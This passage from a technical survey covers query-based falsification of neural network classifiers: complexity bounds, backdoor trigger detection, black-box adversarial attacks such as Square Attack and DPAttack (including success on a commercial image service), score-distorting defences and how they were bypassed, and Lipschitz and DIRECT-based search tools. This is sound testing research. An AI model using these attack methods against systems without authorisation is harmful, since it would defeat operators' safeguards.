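Tolerance does not help with classifiers that give one label at a single point and the other label everywhere else, because the certifier would have to guess the exact point. This class has a VC dimension of 1, the lowest possible for a non-trivial class. The VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible combination. So a low VC dimension, which makes a class easy to learn from examples, does not ensure that it is easy to certify.

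These cases differ in whether each input has a finite witness set, a set of points whose labels always show whether the boundary crosses the permitted region. Ashtiani and colleagues give a sufficient condition. A classifier in the class may cut off part of the permitted region. If every part that can be cut off this way contains one of a finite number of smallest parts, then one query in each smallest part is enough. The diamond's smallest parts are at its four corners, but a disc has none, because every sliver contains a thinner one.

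Witness sets also give an exact link between finding violations and proving there are none. If an attacker can choose all its queries in advance and still find every violation that exists, those queries form a witness set. But nobody has a small witness set for a large neural network, whose boundary can take far more shapes than a straight line.

### How much an attacker has to learn

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, relaxed the requirement to find every violation. Their attacker only has to do half as well as an attacker that knows the classifier completely. It has unlimited computation and knows the task, the data distribution and the training algorithm, but not the training examples or any random choices made in training. After $q$ label queries, it must commit to a plan for altering every possible input.

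Their lower bound comes from counting. Each query has two possible answers, so $q$ queries can lead to at most $2^q$ different plans. Let $s$ be the largest share of possible trained classifiers against which any one plan works. Then $2^q$ plans can work against at most a share $2^q s$. To succeed with probability $1 - \kappa$, the attacker needs

$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{s}.$$

If no single plan works against more than one in a million of the possible classifiers, an attacker needs at least 20 queries for a 99% chance of success. Głuch and Urbanke describe this as an entropy bound. The more the decision boundary varies with the training data, the more the attacker has to learn.

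The bound depends heavily on the training algorithm. In one task, points lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, has a boundary that depends on local details everywhere, so attacking it nearly as well as possible takes a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. Attacking a classifier with a straight boundary takes only two binary searches, however many examples it was trained on.

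However, counting answers can greatly underestimate the number of queries needed. A fixed guess about the location of the one-input dip is right about 1% of the time, so the bound for a 99% chance of success is 7 queries. Seven would be enough only if each answer halved the remaining possibilities. The true number is close to 100, because almost every query returns the same answer and rules out only a small part of the range.

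### Two families with the same statistics

*What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) gives an exact result about backdoors based on this difference. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants during training so that a small pattern, the trigger, makes the network return a chosen target label. Finding a working trigger falsifies the requirement that no permitted pattern has this effect. In the paper, the tester knows a list of $H$ possible networks, each with a different working trigger, but does not know which one it is querying.

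In two constructed families of networks, FAST and SLOW, every trigger has the same success rate on corresponding networks, and each query to a randomly drawn network returns each label with the same probability in both families. But when $H$ is at least 12, guaranteeing a working trigger takes $\log_2(2H/3)$ queries for FAST and $H/3 - 1$ for SLOW.

The reason is which wrong labels the networks return when a trigger fails. With $H = 48$, the main group contains 32 networks. In FAST, the wrong label reveals one binary digit of the network's number within that group, and different triggers reveal different digits, so five queries are enough. In SLOW, the same wrong labels occur equally often, but each query can single out at most one network from a group of 16. In the worst case, the tester eliminates them one by one, which takes 15 queries. If the tester learns only whether the network returned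 the target label, both families need 47 queries.

For any fixed failure probability below 1, the number of queries still grows with $\log H$ for FAST and with $H$ for SLOW. So even a tester who knows exactly how often violations occur and how often each label appears cannot work out from these frequencies alone how many queries are needed.

Hwang and Seok also built the families from real image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18 networks, a common design, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set, with triggers that covered a 4-by-4-pixel corner. For $H$ = 12, 24 and 48, all 6,048 labels they checked matched the theory. The networks remained at least 94.5% accurate on clean images, compared with 95.1% for the network they started from. Since the training deliberately produced these patterns of labels, the experiment shows that ordinary networks can have them, but not how common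 they are.

Having the weights would remove the limit on queries, but the computation would still be hard. Wurm (2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, detecting triggers from a finite set of input values is harder than certifying robustness.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems concern worst cases, such as a function that is flat except for one tiny dip, and nobody trains a network to be like that. If trained networks change more gradually, a point with a low margin will often have a point with a lower margin nearby, and a search can follow the slope instead of covering the whole region. Bachoc and colleagues note that the grid count of $(L/\varepsilon)^d$ is optimal only for the worst functions, and that sequential methods need far fewer queries to find a near-optimal point of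 a more benign one.

An experiment that Głuch and Urbanke cite supports the objection. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with 500 inputs to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. Its estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$, so finding one mistake by random sampling from the data would take around $10^{20}$ queries, as many as in the ten-input example. Yet moving inputs by 0.18 was enough to cause the network to misclassify about half of them. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes roughly $d^2$ numbers to describe for $d$ inputs, or 250,000 for this network. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that on the order of $d^2$ queries are enough for a successful attack. They proved that at least on the order of $d$ are necessary for a simplified model of the network's errors.

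But training does not reliably remove narrow failures. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 samples of a function with one input. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, almost 70 times as high, in a region that barely affects the average.

Berner and colleagues' main theorem is that reconstructing an unknown ReLU network accurately at every input takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of input variables and layers. With 15 input variables, seven layers and an accuracy of 1/1024, it can take more queries than there are atoms in the universe. Choosing the queries adaptively or at random doesn't avoid this growth, but accuracy on average takes only a polynomial number of queries. The theorem doesn't apply directly to falsification, since a tester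 can check whether a network meets one specification without reconstructing the whole network. Berner and colleagues also note that extra knowledge about the function could avoid the bound.

A falsifier can exploit smoothness without proving it, because anyone can check the violation it finds by rerunning the input. A tester who wants to rule out violations has to know that the network is smooth everywhere, and queries cannot establish this, just as they cannot establish the Lipschitz constant. The smoothness of typical networks also gives no protection against a narrow failure that someone planted on purpose, such as a backdoor. The theorems therefore do not predict how many queries a search will need on a typical trained network. They show that any guarantee from queries alone, including any confidence bound a tester calculates after a failed search, must rest on an assumption about the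 network.

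## Local search from outputs alone

When the margin changes gradually, a tester can start from the original image and search nearby inputs for progressively lower margins. The gradient, which lists the margin's slope along each input coordinate, shows which changes lower the margin fastest. A tester who sees only outputs must estimate the gradient or search without it.

### Estimating the gradient

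The most direct estimate uses finite differences, changing one colour value at a time by a small step $h$:

$$g_i \approx \frac{m(x + h e_i) - m(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ is a change of one unit in coordinate $i$ alone. For the ambulance photograph, a full estimate takes 150,529 queries, including one for the starting point. At 60 calls a minute, that is almost 42 hours for a single step. ZOO, an attack from 2017, therefore updates only a few coordinates at a time. It is still expensive. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, list a later rerun of ZOO that averaged 16,800 queries per image.

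A cheaper estimate changes all the coordinates at once. The tester draws $n$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$, whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, and queries a point a short way along each. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual two-point formula:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m(x + \mu u_i) - m(x)}{\mu}\, u_i.$$

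Each term measures the slope along one direction and multiplies the direction by it. If the margin is close to linear around $x$, the estimate is correct on average, and for $d$ coordinates its mean squared error is

$$\frac{d+1}{n}\,\lVert g \rVert^2.$$

With 100 directions, the typical error in the gradient estimate for the photograph is about 39 times as long as the gradient, but the estimate still points slightly in the right direction. The cosine of its angle with the gradient is about $\sqrt{n/d}$, or 0.026, so a short step along the estimate lowers the margin about 2.6% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. The estimate takes 101 queries, compared with 150,529 for the full gradient.

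The saving is smaller than it looks, because most of each step is perpendicular to the gradient. If the margin curves, this sideways movement can raise it, so the steps must be shorter. If the tester knows only an upper limit on the curvature, the guaranteed fall in the margin per query is about the same as with full finite differences. If the tester knows only a limit on the slope, the guarantee is weaker, and Javeri and colleagues proved a bound on the number of steps that grows with $d^3$.

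Random directions let a search take its first steps after few queries, but the total number of queries it needs still depends on the input's dimension. Attacks that succeed within tens or hundreds of queries also exploit regularities in images and networks. Roith and colleagues exploited such regularities by running the natural evolution strategy (NES), which uses random directions in opposite pairs, on a coarse grid of changes instead of on individual pixels. Their attack averaged 1,044 queries on a ResNet-50, a common image classifier.

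### Signs instead of slopes

Local robustness limits the change to each colour value separately, so the signs of the slopes matter more than their sizes. If the margin were linear, it would be smallest at a corner of the allowed region, where every colour value has moved by the full amount, down if its slope is positive and up if it is negative. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that needs gradient access, makes this move. A black-box search can imitate it by finding one sign for each colour value.

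The search can succeed even if nearly half of those signs are wrong. Suppose every slope in the ambulance photograph has magnitude 0.005 and each colour value may change by 8/255. The effects cancel if half the signs are right, but if 52% are right, the margin falls by 0.94, more than the original margin of 0.8. High dimension means that estimating the gradient takes many queries, but it also lets many tiny effects add up.

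A random pattern almost always gets between 49.6% and 50.4% of the signs right, so the tester has to search for a better one. SignHunter (2019) flips the signs of a large group of coordinates, keeps the flip if the margin falls, then repeats this with smaller groups. Parsimonious (2019) starts with every colour value lowered by the full amount and raises groups of them when this lowers the margin.

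Testing coordinates in groups works well when neighbouring slopes have the same sign. Take four coordinates with slopes 3, 2, −4 and −2, and start with all four raised by one unit. The margin changes by 3 + 2 − 4 − 2 = −1. The first test flips the first pair, which brings the total change to −11, the lowest possible value. If the slopes come in the order 3, −4, 2, −2, flipping either pair doesn't lower the margin, because the effects within each pair largely cancel. The search then has to test single coordinates, and it reaches −11 only on the fifth test overall.

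### Fitting a model to past queries

BOBYQA (Bound Optimization BY Quadratic Approximation) is a general-purpose optimiser that fits a quadratic function to a set of past results. It then moves to the function's lowest point within a trust region, the neighbourhood in which the function should be accurate.

A full quadratic function of 150,528 variables has about 11 billion coefficients, and fitting them all would take as many queries. BOBYQA uses far fewer points. Many quadratics match those points, and it chooses the one whose curvature terms differ least from the previous model's. The memory it needs still grows at least with the square of the number of variables. Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*, therefore applied it to a small batch of variables at a time:

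1. Divide the image into a few large blocks and choose a batch of $b$ blocks, starting with those that contrast most with their neighbours.
2. Query the current image and $b$ copies, each with one block changed, and fit a model to the results.
3. Find the model's lowest point within the perturbation limit and query the network there.
4. Replace the least informative old point with the new one, refit the model, and repeat until the batch has used its share of the queries.
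5. Move to the next batch. After covering the whole image, start again with smaller blocks.

A linear model worked best in their tests, so the version they compared with other attacks has no curvature terms. Its first $b+1$ queries give finite differences over blocks.

### Square Attack

Square Attack (2020) uses random search instead of estimating gradients. It first adds random vertical stripes to the image, using the full permitted change. At each step it picks a square at random and shifts each colour channel inside the square up or down by the full amount. It keeps the square only if the margin falls. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Each step takes one query because the margin of the current image is already known.

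Square Attack uses squares because convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the whole image, are particularly vulnerable to them. Roith and colleagues gave NES a fixed set of 50 squares and let it adjust their sizes and positions. Within 10,000 queries, it failed on 17.2% of images on ResNet-50, while Square Attack failed on none. Square Attack's efficiency evidently also depends on adding squares one at a time and keeping only those that help.

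### Searching with a group of candidates

Consensus-based optimisation maintains a group of candidate images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and computes a weighted average of them,

$$c = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{-\alpha m(x_i)}}{\sum_i e^{-\alpha m(x_i)}},$$

in which candidates with lower margins count for more. A larger $\alpha$ strengthens this preference. Each candidate then moves towards $c$ and receives a random change, which is larger the further the candidate is from $c$. The group explores widely at first and contracts as the candidates come together.

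Roith and colleagues proved that a variant drawing all new candidates around $c$ approximates gradient descent, as NES does. The proof assumes a smooth margin and an unlimited number of candidates. In their experiments, the variant and NES performed almost identically. The original version behaved differently and was often much faster.

### How the score-based searches compare

The table shows results for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as a success, on Inception-v3, another image classifier. Each colour value could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit is nearly 13/255, looser than the 8/255 in the ambulance example. The query budget was 10,000, and the means and medians cover only successful attacks.

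| Method | Date of results | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2026 | 1.6% | 1,388 | 1,072 |
| Parsimonious | 2019 (history) | 1.5% | 722 | 237 |
| SignHunter | 2019 (history) | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Consensus-based | 2026 | 1.5% | 417 | 120 |
| Consensus-based, with random squares | 2026 | 1.2% | 227 | 30 |
| Square Attack | 2020 (history) | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |

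Consensus-based search used less than a third as many queries as NES, but Square Attack's figures from 2020 are still the best in the table. On VGG-16, an older network, Square Attack's median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of its successful attacks.

Roith and colleagues ran NES and the consensus-based searches themselves and copied the other figures from earlier papers, so the images and network weights may differ. Such differences can affect the results considerably. For SimBA-DCT, an older attack that changes one wave pattern in the image at a time, the original paper reported success on 97.8% of images with an average of 1,283 queries, while Roith and colleagues' rerun succeeded on 86.9% with an average of 2,112. Gaps such as the one between 197 and 227 queries are therefore too small to establish which method is better.

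Consensus-based search lost much of its advantage in targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. On Inception-v3, with a budget of 100,000 queries, it failed on 3.5% of images and averaged 14,478 queries, while NES failed on 1.7% and averaged 10,164. On VGG-16, consensus-based search still used fewer queries than NES. Roith and colleagues suggest a reason based on a two-dimensional example in which the violations lay in a small area at the edge of the permitted region. Averaging points inside the region tends to pull the group away from the edge.

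The ranking can also change with how the network was trained. In 2020, Ughi and colleagues compared five searches on targeted attacks against ResNet-50 networks. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded in 97% of cases, Parsimonious in 94% and BOBYQA in 88%. They then tested networks that had undergone adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. On larger ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 0.1 and 15,000 queries, Parsimonious succeeded in 33% of cases, BOBYQA in 24% and Square Attack in 7%.

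The size of the permitted change also mattered. At the smallest limit tested on ImageNet, BOBYQA's success rate was 1.42 times Square Attack's. BOBYQA probably did relatively well there because a linear model is more accurate over a small region. Testers therefore have reason to run at least two searches that work differently, especially on a network trained to resist attacks.

### Searching with labels only

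A label gives only the sign of the margin. This sign is usually positive everywhere close to a correctly classified image, so finite differences of the label are all zero there.

Label-only searches therefore minimise the distance to the decision boundary. For a direction $v$, this is

$$r(v) = \min\{\, r > 0 : \text{the label of } x + rv \text{ is wrong} \,\}.$$

If every entry of $v$ is +1 or −1, $r(v)$ is the smallest change to each colour value, in the direction $v$, that produces a wrong label. The search succeeds once $r(v)$ is within the perturbation limit.

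The tester measures the distance by bisection. After finding a point along $v$ with a wrong label, the tester queries the midpoint between that point and the original image, keeps the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten halvings locate a boundary crossing to within a thousandth of the starting interval. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches use about 20 queries per direction in practice. If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection may not find the nearest crossing.

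Labels are much more informative at the boundary, where a small move can change the label. HopSkipJump (2020) queries random points around a boundary point. It adds up the directions that gave a wrong label and subtracts those that gave the right one to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Sign-OPT (2020) makes small random changes to the direction $v$ and queries each new direction at the current distance. A wrong label there means the new direction reaches the boundary sooner. Sign-OPT typically tries 200 changes before each step.

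On a nearly flat boundary, the cosine between such an estimate and the true direction is about $\sqrt{2n/(\pi d)}$. With scores it is $\sqrt{n/d}$, so label-only search needs only $\pi/2$ (about 1.6) times as many queries to estimate the direction equally well. Many of the extra queries in label-only search come from starting far outside the permitted region and from finding the boundary again after each step.

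RayS (2020) considers only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. It starts with +1 everywhere and flips the signs in half of the image at a time, then in quarters, eighths and so on, keeping any flip that brings the boundary closer. This repeated halving is known as dyadic search. ADBA (2025) avoids most of the bisection by testing two candidate directions at the same distance. If both give a wrong label, it reduces the distance until only one of them does.

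### A better starting direction

Liu and colleagues' DPAttack replaces the uniform starting direction of RayS and ADBA with one derived from the original image without any queries. It divides the image into small blocks and describes each one as a sum of wave patterns, as JPEG compression does. It then measures how much the strength of each pattern varies from block to block, generates random changes with the same variation, and keeps only their signs. On ResNet-50, the average change needed to reach a wrong label was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.518 for RayS and 0.354 for ADBA.

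The resulting signs form runs, stretches of consecutive colour values with the same sign. DPAttack flips whole runs, singly or in groups, instead of cutting the image at fixed midpoints. An ImageNet photograph has roughly 6,000 to 20,000 runs, depending on the block size, far fewer than its 150,528 colour values.

Liu and colleagues also derived bounds on the number of queries needed to recover all the signs of the gradient. Suppose these signs form $K$ blocks, where block $k$ contains $|B_k|$ consecutive values and overlaps $\gamma_k$ runs of the starting direction. Up to constant factors, the bounds are

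$$T_{\text{dyadic}} \ge \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log_2 \frac{d}{|B_k|}, \qquad T_{\text{pattern}} \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_k.$$

The bounds assume that the gradient has constant signs within each block. They also assume that the starting direction is right slightly more than half the time, on average, in any run that lies entirely inside a block.

The lower bound for dyadic search can't hold in general. If the image is divided into $K$ equal blocks that line up with the successive halvings, testing every piece down to the size of one block recovers every sign in fewer than $2K$ tests, but the formula gives a minimum of $K \log_2 K$. The proof counts a separate series of halvings for each block, although the blocks share most of the early ones.

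The upper bound doesn't match the algorithm either. The gradients Liu and colleagues measured had more than 50,000 blocks, and a search that flips at most 20,000 runs, each as a whole unit, cannot reproduce all of them. But an attack can succeed without getting every sign right, so the experiments are better evidence of DPAttack's efficiency than the theorem is.

The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet photographs on which each label-only attack succeeded against ResNet-50, with a limit of 0.05.

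| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

DPAttack's advantage is large at 50 queries and almost gone at 3,000. With 200 images, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. For example, HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 20.0% to 16.5% when the budget rose from 300 to 400 queries.

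DPAttack's two parts work best together. Against a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, ADBA's search from its usual uniform start succeeded on 75.5% of images within 500 queries. DPAttack's starting direction raised this to 77.0%, and adding its search by runs raised it to 85.5%. Searching by runs from the uniform start made no difference, because a uniform direction has no runs to follow.

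DPAttack's advantage at small budgets also appeared on a larger model, a version of CLIP, which matches images with text. DPAttack succeeded on 39.5% of images within 50 queries, and ADBA on 7.5%. On Google's commercial image-labelling service, DPAttack succeeded on every test image with an average of 19 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 53%. The advantage was much smaller on an adversarially trained network, where DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries and ADBA on 45.0%.

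Hiding the scores now gives an ordinary classifier little protection. On ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05, DPAttack averaged 180 queries using labels alone, while Square Attack averaged 73 using scores. These figures come from different experiments, but both are far fewer than the 150,529 queries needed for a single finite-difference estimate.

### Misleading outputs

Rounding can hide a slope. If the slope is 0.005, changing one colour value by 8/255 changes the margin by less than 0.0002, which doesn't show when the network reports scores to two decimal places. A finite-difference search would then measure a slope of zero. Changing all 4,800 values in a 40-by-40-pixel square by 8/255 each moves the margin by about 0.011, even if the signs of the slopes are random. Searches that make large changes are therefore less affected by rounding.

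Random noise is most harmful when the steps are small, because the two-point formula divides the error in each difference by the step size. Noise can also stall an accept-or-reject search. If the current image received an unusually low reading, the search may reject real improvements until it queries that image again. Averaging repeated queries solves both problems but requires more queries. Javeri and colleagues point out that attackers with a large enough query budget can average away the noise that many defences add.

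Noisy labels disrupt bisection because one wrong label makes the search keep the wrong half. If each label is wrong 10% of the time, a ten-step bisection has a 35% chance of containing no errors. Taking the majority of five queries at each step raises this to about 92% but requires five times as many queries.

Some defences deliberately distort the scores without changing the label. Averaging doesn't help against a fixed distortion, since the same input always gives the same false score. A defence called AAA (2022) divides the range of margins into intervals and, in its simplest form, reverses the order within each one. Fu and colleagues proposed Dashed Line Defense (DLD), which alternates between a rising line and a falling one. The table shows what a tester would see for three successively better candidates if the intervals have length 1. For DLD, it uses the switching points and slopes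 from an example by Fu and colleagues.

| True margin | Margin shown by AAA | Margin shown by DLD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.825 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.105 |

Under AAA, a normal search rejects both improvements because the visible margin rises. An attacker who notices this can search for higher margins instead. A later version of AAA mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent this, but Fu and colleagues got past it by reversing the search direction whenever progress stalled, which lowered the network's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Under DLD, a search for lower margins rejects both improvements, while a search for higher margins accepts only the first.

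Javeri and colleagues designed a defence that uses the network's own gradients. It changes the reported probabilities by a limited amount so that the gradient of the visible margin points as far as possible from the gradient of the true margin. Searches that estimate gradients then move in the wrong direction, and accept-or-reject searches keep harmful changes and discard useful ones.

These defences don't change the label, so they remove no violations. Fu and colleagues state that DLD does not affect label-only attacks. A tester whose score-based search fails should therefore repeat it using only labels, which may take just a few hundred queries on an ordinary classifier. If the label-only search succeeds, the scores were probably misleading.

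## Choosing queries with a model of the system

Square Attack and the other local searches do almost no computation between queries, which suits a classifier that answers in a fraction of a millisecond. When one query is a 12-minute run on a hardware rig, a tester can spend seconds or minutes choosing it. Several families of methods use that time to model how the margin varies over the whole input region. The model also helps a search leave a local minimum of the margin that contains no violation, where a local search would get stuck.

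### Dividing the input space

DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", is a general-purpose minimiser from 1993 that needs only function values. Finkel (2003), in *DIRECT Optimization Algorithm User Guide*, describes its steps:

1. Rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, and query the centre of the resulting box.
2. Along each input, query two more points, one on either side of the centre at a third of the box's width.
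3. Cut the box into thirds along each input in turn, so that every queried point becomes the centre of its own smaller box. The first cut goes along the input that gave the lowest new margin, which leaves the best points in the largest boxes.
4. Select the promising boxes, split each one along its longest sides in the same way, and repeat.

The selection rule is the clever part. If the margin's Lipschitz constant were $K$, a box of size $d_j$ (the distance from its centre to a corner) with margin $m_j$ at its centre could contain a margin as low as $m_j - K d_j$. DIRECT doesn't know $K$, so it selects every box that would have the lowest such value for some positive $K$:

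$$m_j - K d_j \le m_i - K d_i \quad \text{for every other box } i.$$

Suppose box A has size 0.5 and margin 0.9, box B has size 0.1 and margin 0.4, and box C has size 0.1 and margin 0.6. For any $K$ below 1.25, B has the lowest possible value, and for any $K$ above 1.25, A does. DIRECT splits A and B but not C, because B is the same size as C and has a lower margin. Each round therefore refines the area around good results and explores large boxes that it has barely sampled. A second condition skips boxes that could improve on the best margin only by a negligible amount.

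Finkel's example is a standard two-input test function with a minimum of 3. DIRECT reached 3.65 after 37 queries and 3.0001 after 191. But Finkel warns that convergence to the global minimum may take an exhaustive search.

The one-input network with a narrow dip shows when that happens. Until a query lands in the dip, every margin is 1, so the rule selects only the largest boxes and DIRECT fills in an even grid. It finds the violation between its 28th and 81st query. On the ten-input version, with the dip centred at 0.637 in every coordinate, a grid with the same spacing takes about $10^{19}$ queries.

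### Lipschitz search on neural networks

If the tester does know a valid Lipschitz constant $K$, the results also give a lower bound. With one input, the margin between two neighbouring queries $a < b$ cannot fall below

$$\frac{m(a) + m(b)}{2} - \frac{K(b-a)}{2}.$$

Plotted over the whole range, these limits form a sawtooth curve. The search always queries at the curve's lowest point, which raises the bound there, and it can stop once the lowest point is above zero. On the one-input network with $K = 200$, this search finds the violation between its 34th and 65th query. If the network had no dip, the search would need 129 queries to prove that there was no violation.

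*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) applies this sawtooth search to networks in a tool called DeepGO. When several inputs vary, DeepGO nests the searches, so evaluating one value of the first input requires minimising over the second, and so on down to the last. If each search took ten queries, eight inputs would take $10^8$. Ruan and colleagues reduce the number of queries by working on the most promising sub-search first, but they still varied only two inputs in one set of experiments and eight pixels of a small digit image in another. For one image of a zero, they found that no change to one group of eight pixels could lower the network's confidence in "zero" below 74.36%.

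That result depends on the Lipschitz constant. Ruan and colleagues show how to compute one from the weights, layer by layer, so a DeepGO proof requires more than black-box access. They also offer a faster option that estimates $K$ as the steepest slope between neighbouring queries times a safety factor. They argue that the estimate becomes large enough as the queries fill the range, but the search may stop long before that. On the one-input network, the first two queries, at 0 and 1, both return 1. The estimate of $K$ is therefore zero, the lower bound equals the best margin found, and the search stops with the wrong answer.

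DeepNNC uses the same nested search on control systems with a neural network controller, and it needs only black-box access. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, state that it is sound even if interrupted at any point. Their proof assumes that the Lipschitz constants are large enough, but the tool estimates them from sampled slopes, so the two-query failure applies here too. In their largest case, an aircraft with six uncertain starting values, they cut the width of each range from 1 to 0.1, which left a millionth of the original region.

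GeoRobust (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*) uses DIRECT to search for the rotation, shift and change of scale that most lower a classifier's margin on a photograph. The search runs over at most four numbers (an angle, two shifts and a scale factor) rather than individual colour values. Because a graphics card can process many images at once, GeoRobust also splits boxes that narrowly miss DIRECT's selection rule, which takes more queries but fewer rounds.

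On a ResNet-50, GeoRobust used roughly 2,000 to 4,000 queries per image, compared with 250,000 for the reference grid search. When all four numbers could vary, both methods rated 46% of the images as robust. Random sampling rated 49% as robust, so it missed some violations.

Wang and colleagues prove that the gap between the best margin found and the true minimum shrinks with the number of rounds $T$:

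$$\text{gap} < K\,(T+1)^{-1/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of searched parameters and $K$ is the true, unknown Lipschitz constant. If $K$ were 10, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 with four parameters would take $10^8$ rounds. The few thousand queries in the experiments are therefore evidence that the margin was easy to search. They come nowhere near the guarantee.

GeoRobust also reports a lower bound and calls an image verified when this bound is positive. The bound is valid only if the steepest slope seen so far is at least the margin's maximum slope, and if the minimum lies in the box that currently looks best. No query can confirm either condition. Even with these assumptions, the bound is often too low to verify an image. On a Swin vision transformer, the search found no violation for 34.6% of images, but only 13.2% counted as verified.

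| Tool | Search method | Inputs varied | Reported effort | What its lower bound assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGO | Nested sawtooth | 2 or 8 | About 5 seconds per network with 2 inputs | A valid Lipschitz constant, computed from the weights |
| GeoRobust | DIRECT | 1 to 4 | Roughly 2,000 to 4,000 queries per image | The steepest sampled slope is steep enough, and the minimum is in the best box |
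| DeepNNC | Nested sawtooth | Up to 6 | 0.4 to 3.7 seconds on six benchmarks | Sampled slopes, times a safety factor, are steep enough |

*SORA*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues, describes another black-box analyser that relies on Lipschitz continuity and has a global convergence guarantee. The paper reports that the analyser works on very deep networks with many neurons. In all these tools, the size of the network affects how much computation each query takes, while the number of queries depends on how many inputs vary and how steep the margin is. The tools can analyse very large networks as long as the specification leaves only a few numbers free.

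### Shrinking the search around good results

DIRECT keeps every box in case it needs to return to one. Discarding the parts of the input region that look unpromising takes less work. FFN, the falsifier in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, does this on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and four turns, and the network recommends the action with the lowest score.

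FFN starts from the specification. One of the ten standard properties concerns a distant, much slower intruder, and requires that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score, since that would make it the least recommended action. FFN therefore looks for inputs that raise this score:

1. Query 150 random inputs from the current ranges, and stop if one is a violation.
2. Pick one of the best samples and one of the five inputs at random, and narrow that input's range to cut off the worse samples.
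3. Repeat until every range is narrower than $10^{-6}$, then restart with new random numbers. Give up after 60 seconds.

The restarts are necessary because step 2 may cut off the only violations.

FFN found a violation in every case where the verifier NNENUM had shown that one exists. The paper lists query counts for the 43 cases in which at least 90% of 100 runs succeeded. The median was 100 queries, with a range of 1 to 69,740. In 25 of the 43 cases the average was below 150, so the first random batch usually contained a violation, without any narrowing. The narrowing mattered in the harder cases, five of which took more than 10,000 queries. The list omits eight known violations that FFN found less reliably, which makes the typical query count look lower than it is.

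*SOCRATES* (2020), a platform that combines several methods of analysing networks, ran an optimisation-based search for violations of the "clear of conflict" property on 36 of the same networks. It found violations on 28 of them, while FFN found violations on at least 33.

FFN raises or lowers a single output, which is a crude substitute for the margin because raising the "clear of conflict" score doesn't help if another score rises faster. *DeepOpt* instead combines the network and the whole specification into one function and gives it to a black-box optimiser. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the *DeepOpt* paper, describes the construction. As in control systems, "and" takes the smallest margin and "or" takes the largest. For the property above, the result is the highest of the other four scores minus the "clear of conflict" score. Any optimiser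 can minimise this number, for any specification written in this form.

*DeepOpt* reports that it needs very few queries. FFN's query counts range from 1 to 69,740 on networks of identical size, which suggests that any such count depends mostly on the property and on how common its violations are. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues use the search to repair networks. They retrain the network on the violations the search finds, search again, and call a verifier only when the search finds none. The verifier sometimes finds a violation that the search missed.

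### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a probabilistic surrogate to all past queries and uses it to decide where to query next. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts a normal distribution for the margin at every unqueried input. It starts from a rule for how strongly the margins at two inputs are correlated, such as

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

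where $s$ is the typical size of the variation and $\ell$ is the distance over which margins remain similar. After $n$ queries with margins $\mathbf{m}$, the predicted mean and variance at $x$ are

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}^{\top} C^{-1} \mathbf{m}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = s^2 - \mathbf{k}^{\top} C^{-1} \mathbf{k}.$$

Here $C$ contains the correlations among the queried inputs, and $\mathbf{k}$ contains the correlations between those inputs and $x$. The formulas assume an average margin of zero before any query. $\sigma$ is small near past queries and returns to $s$ far from them.

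The next query goes where the expected improvement on the best margin so far, $m^*$, is largest:

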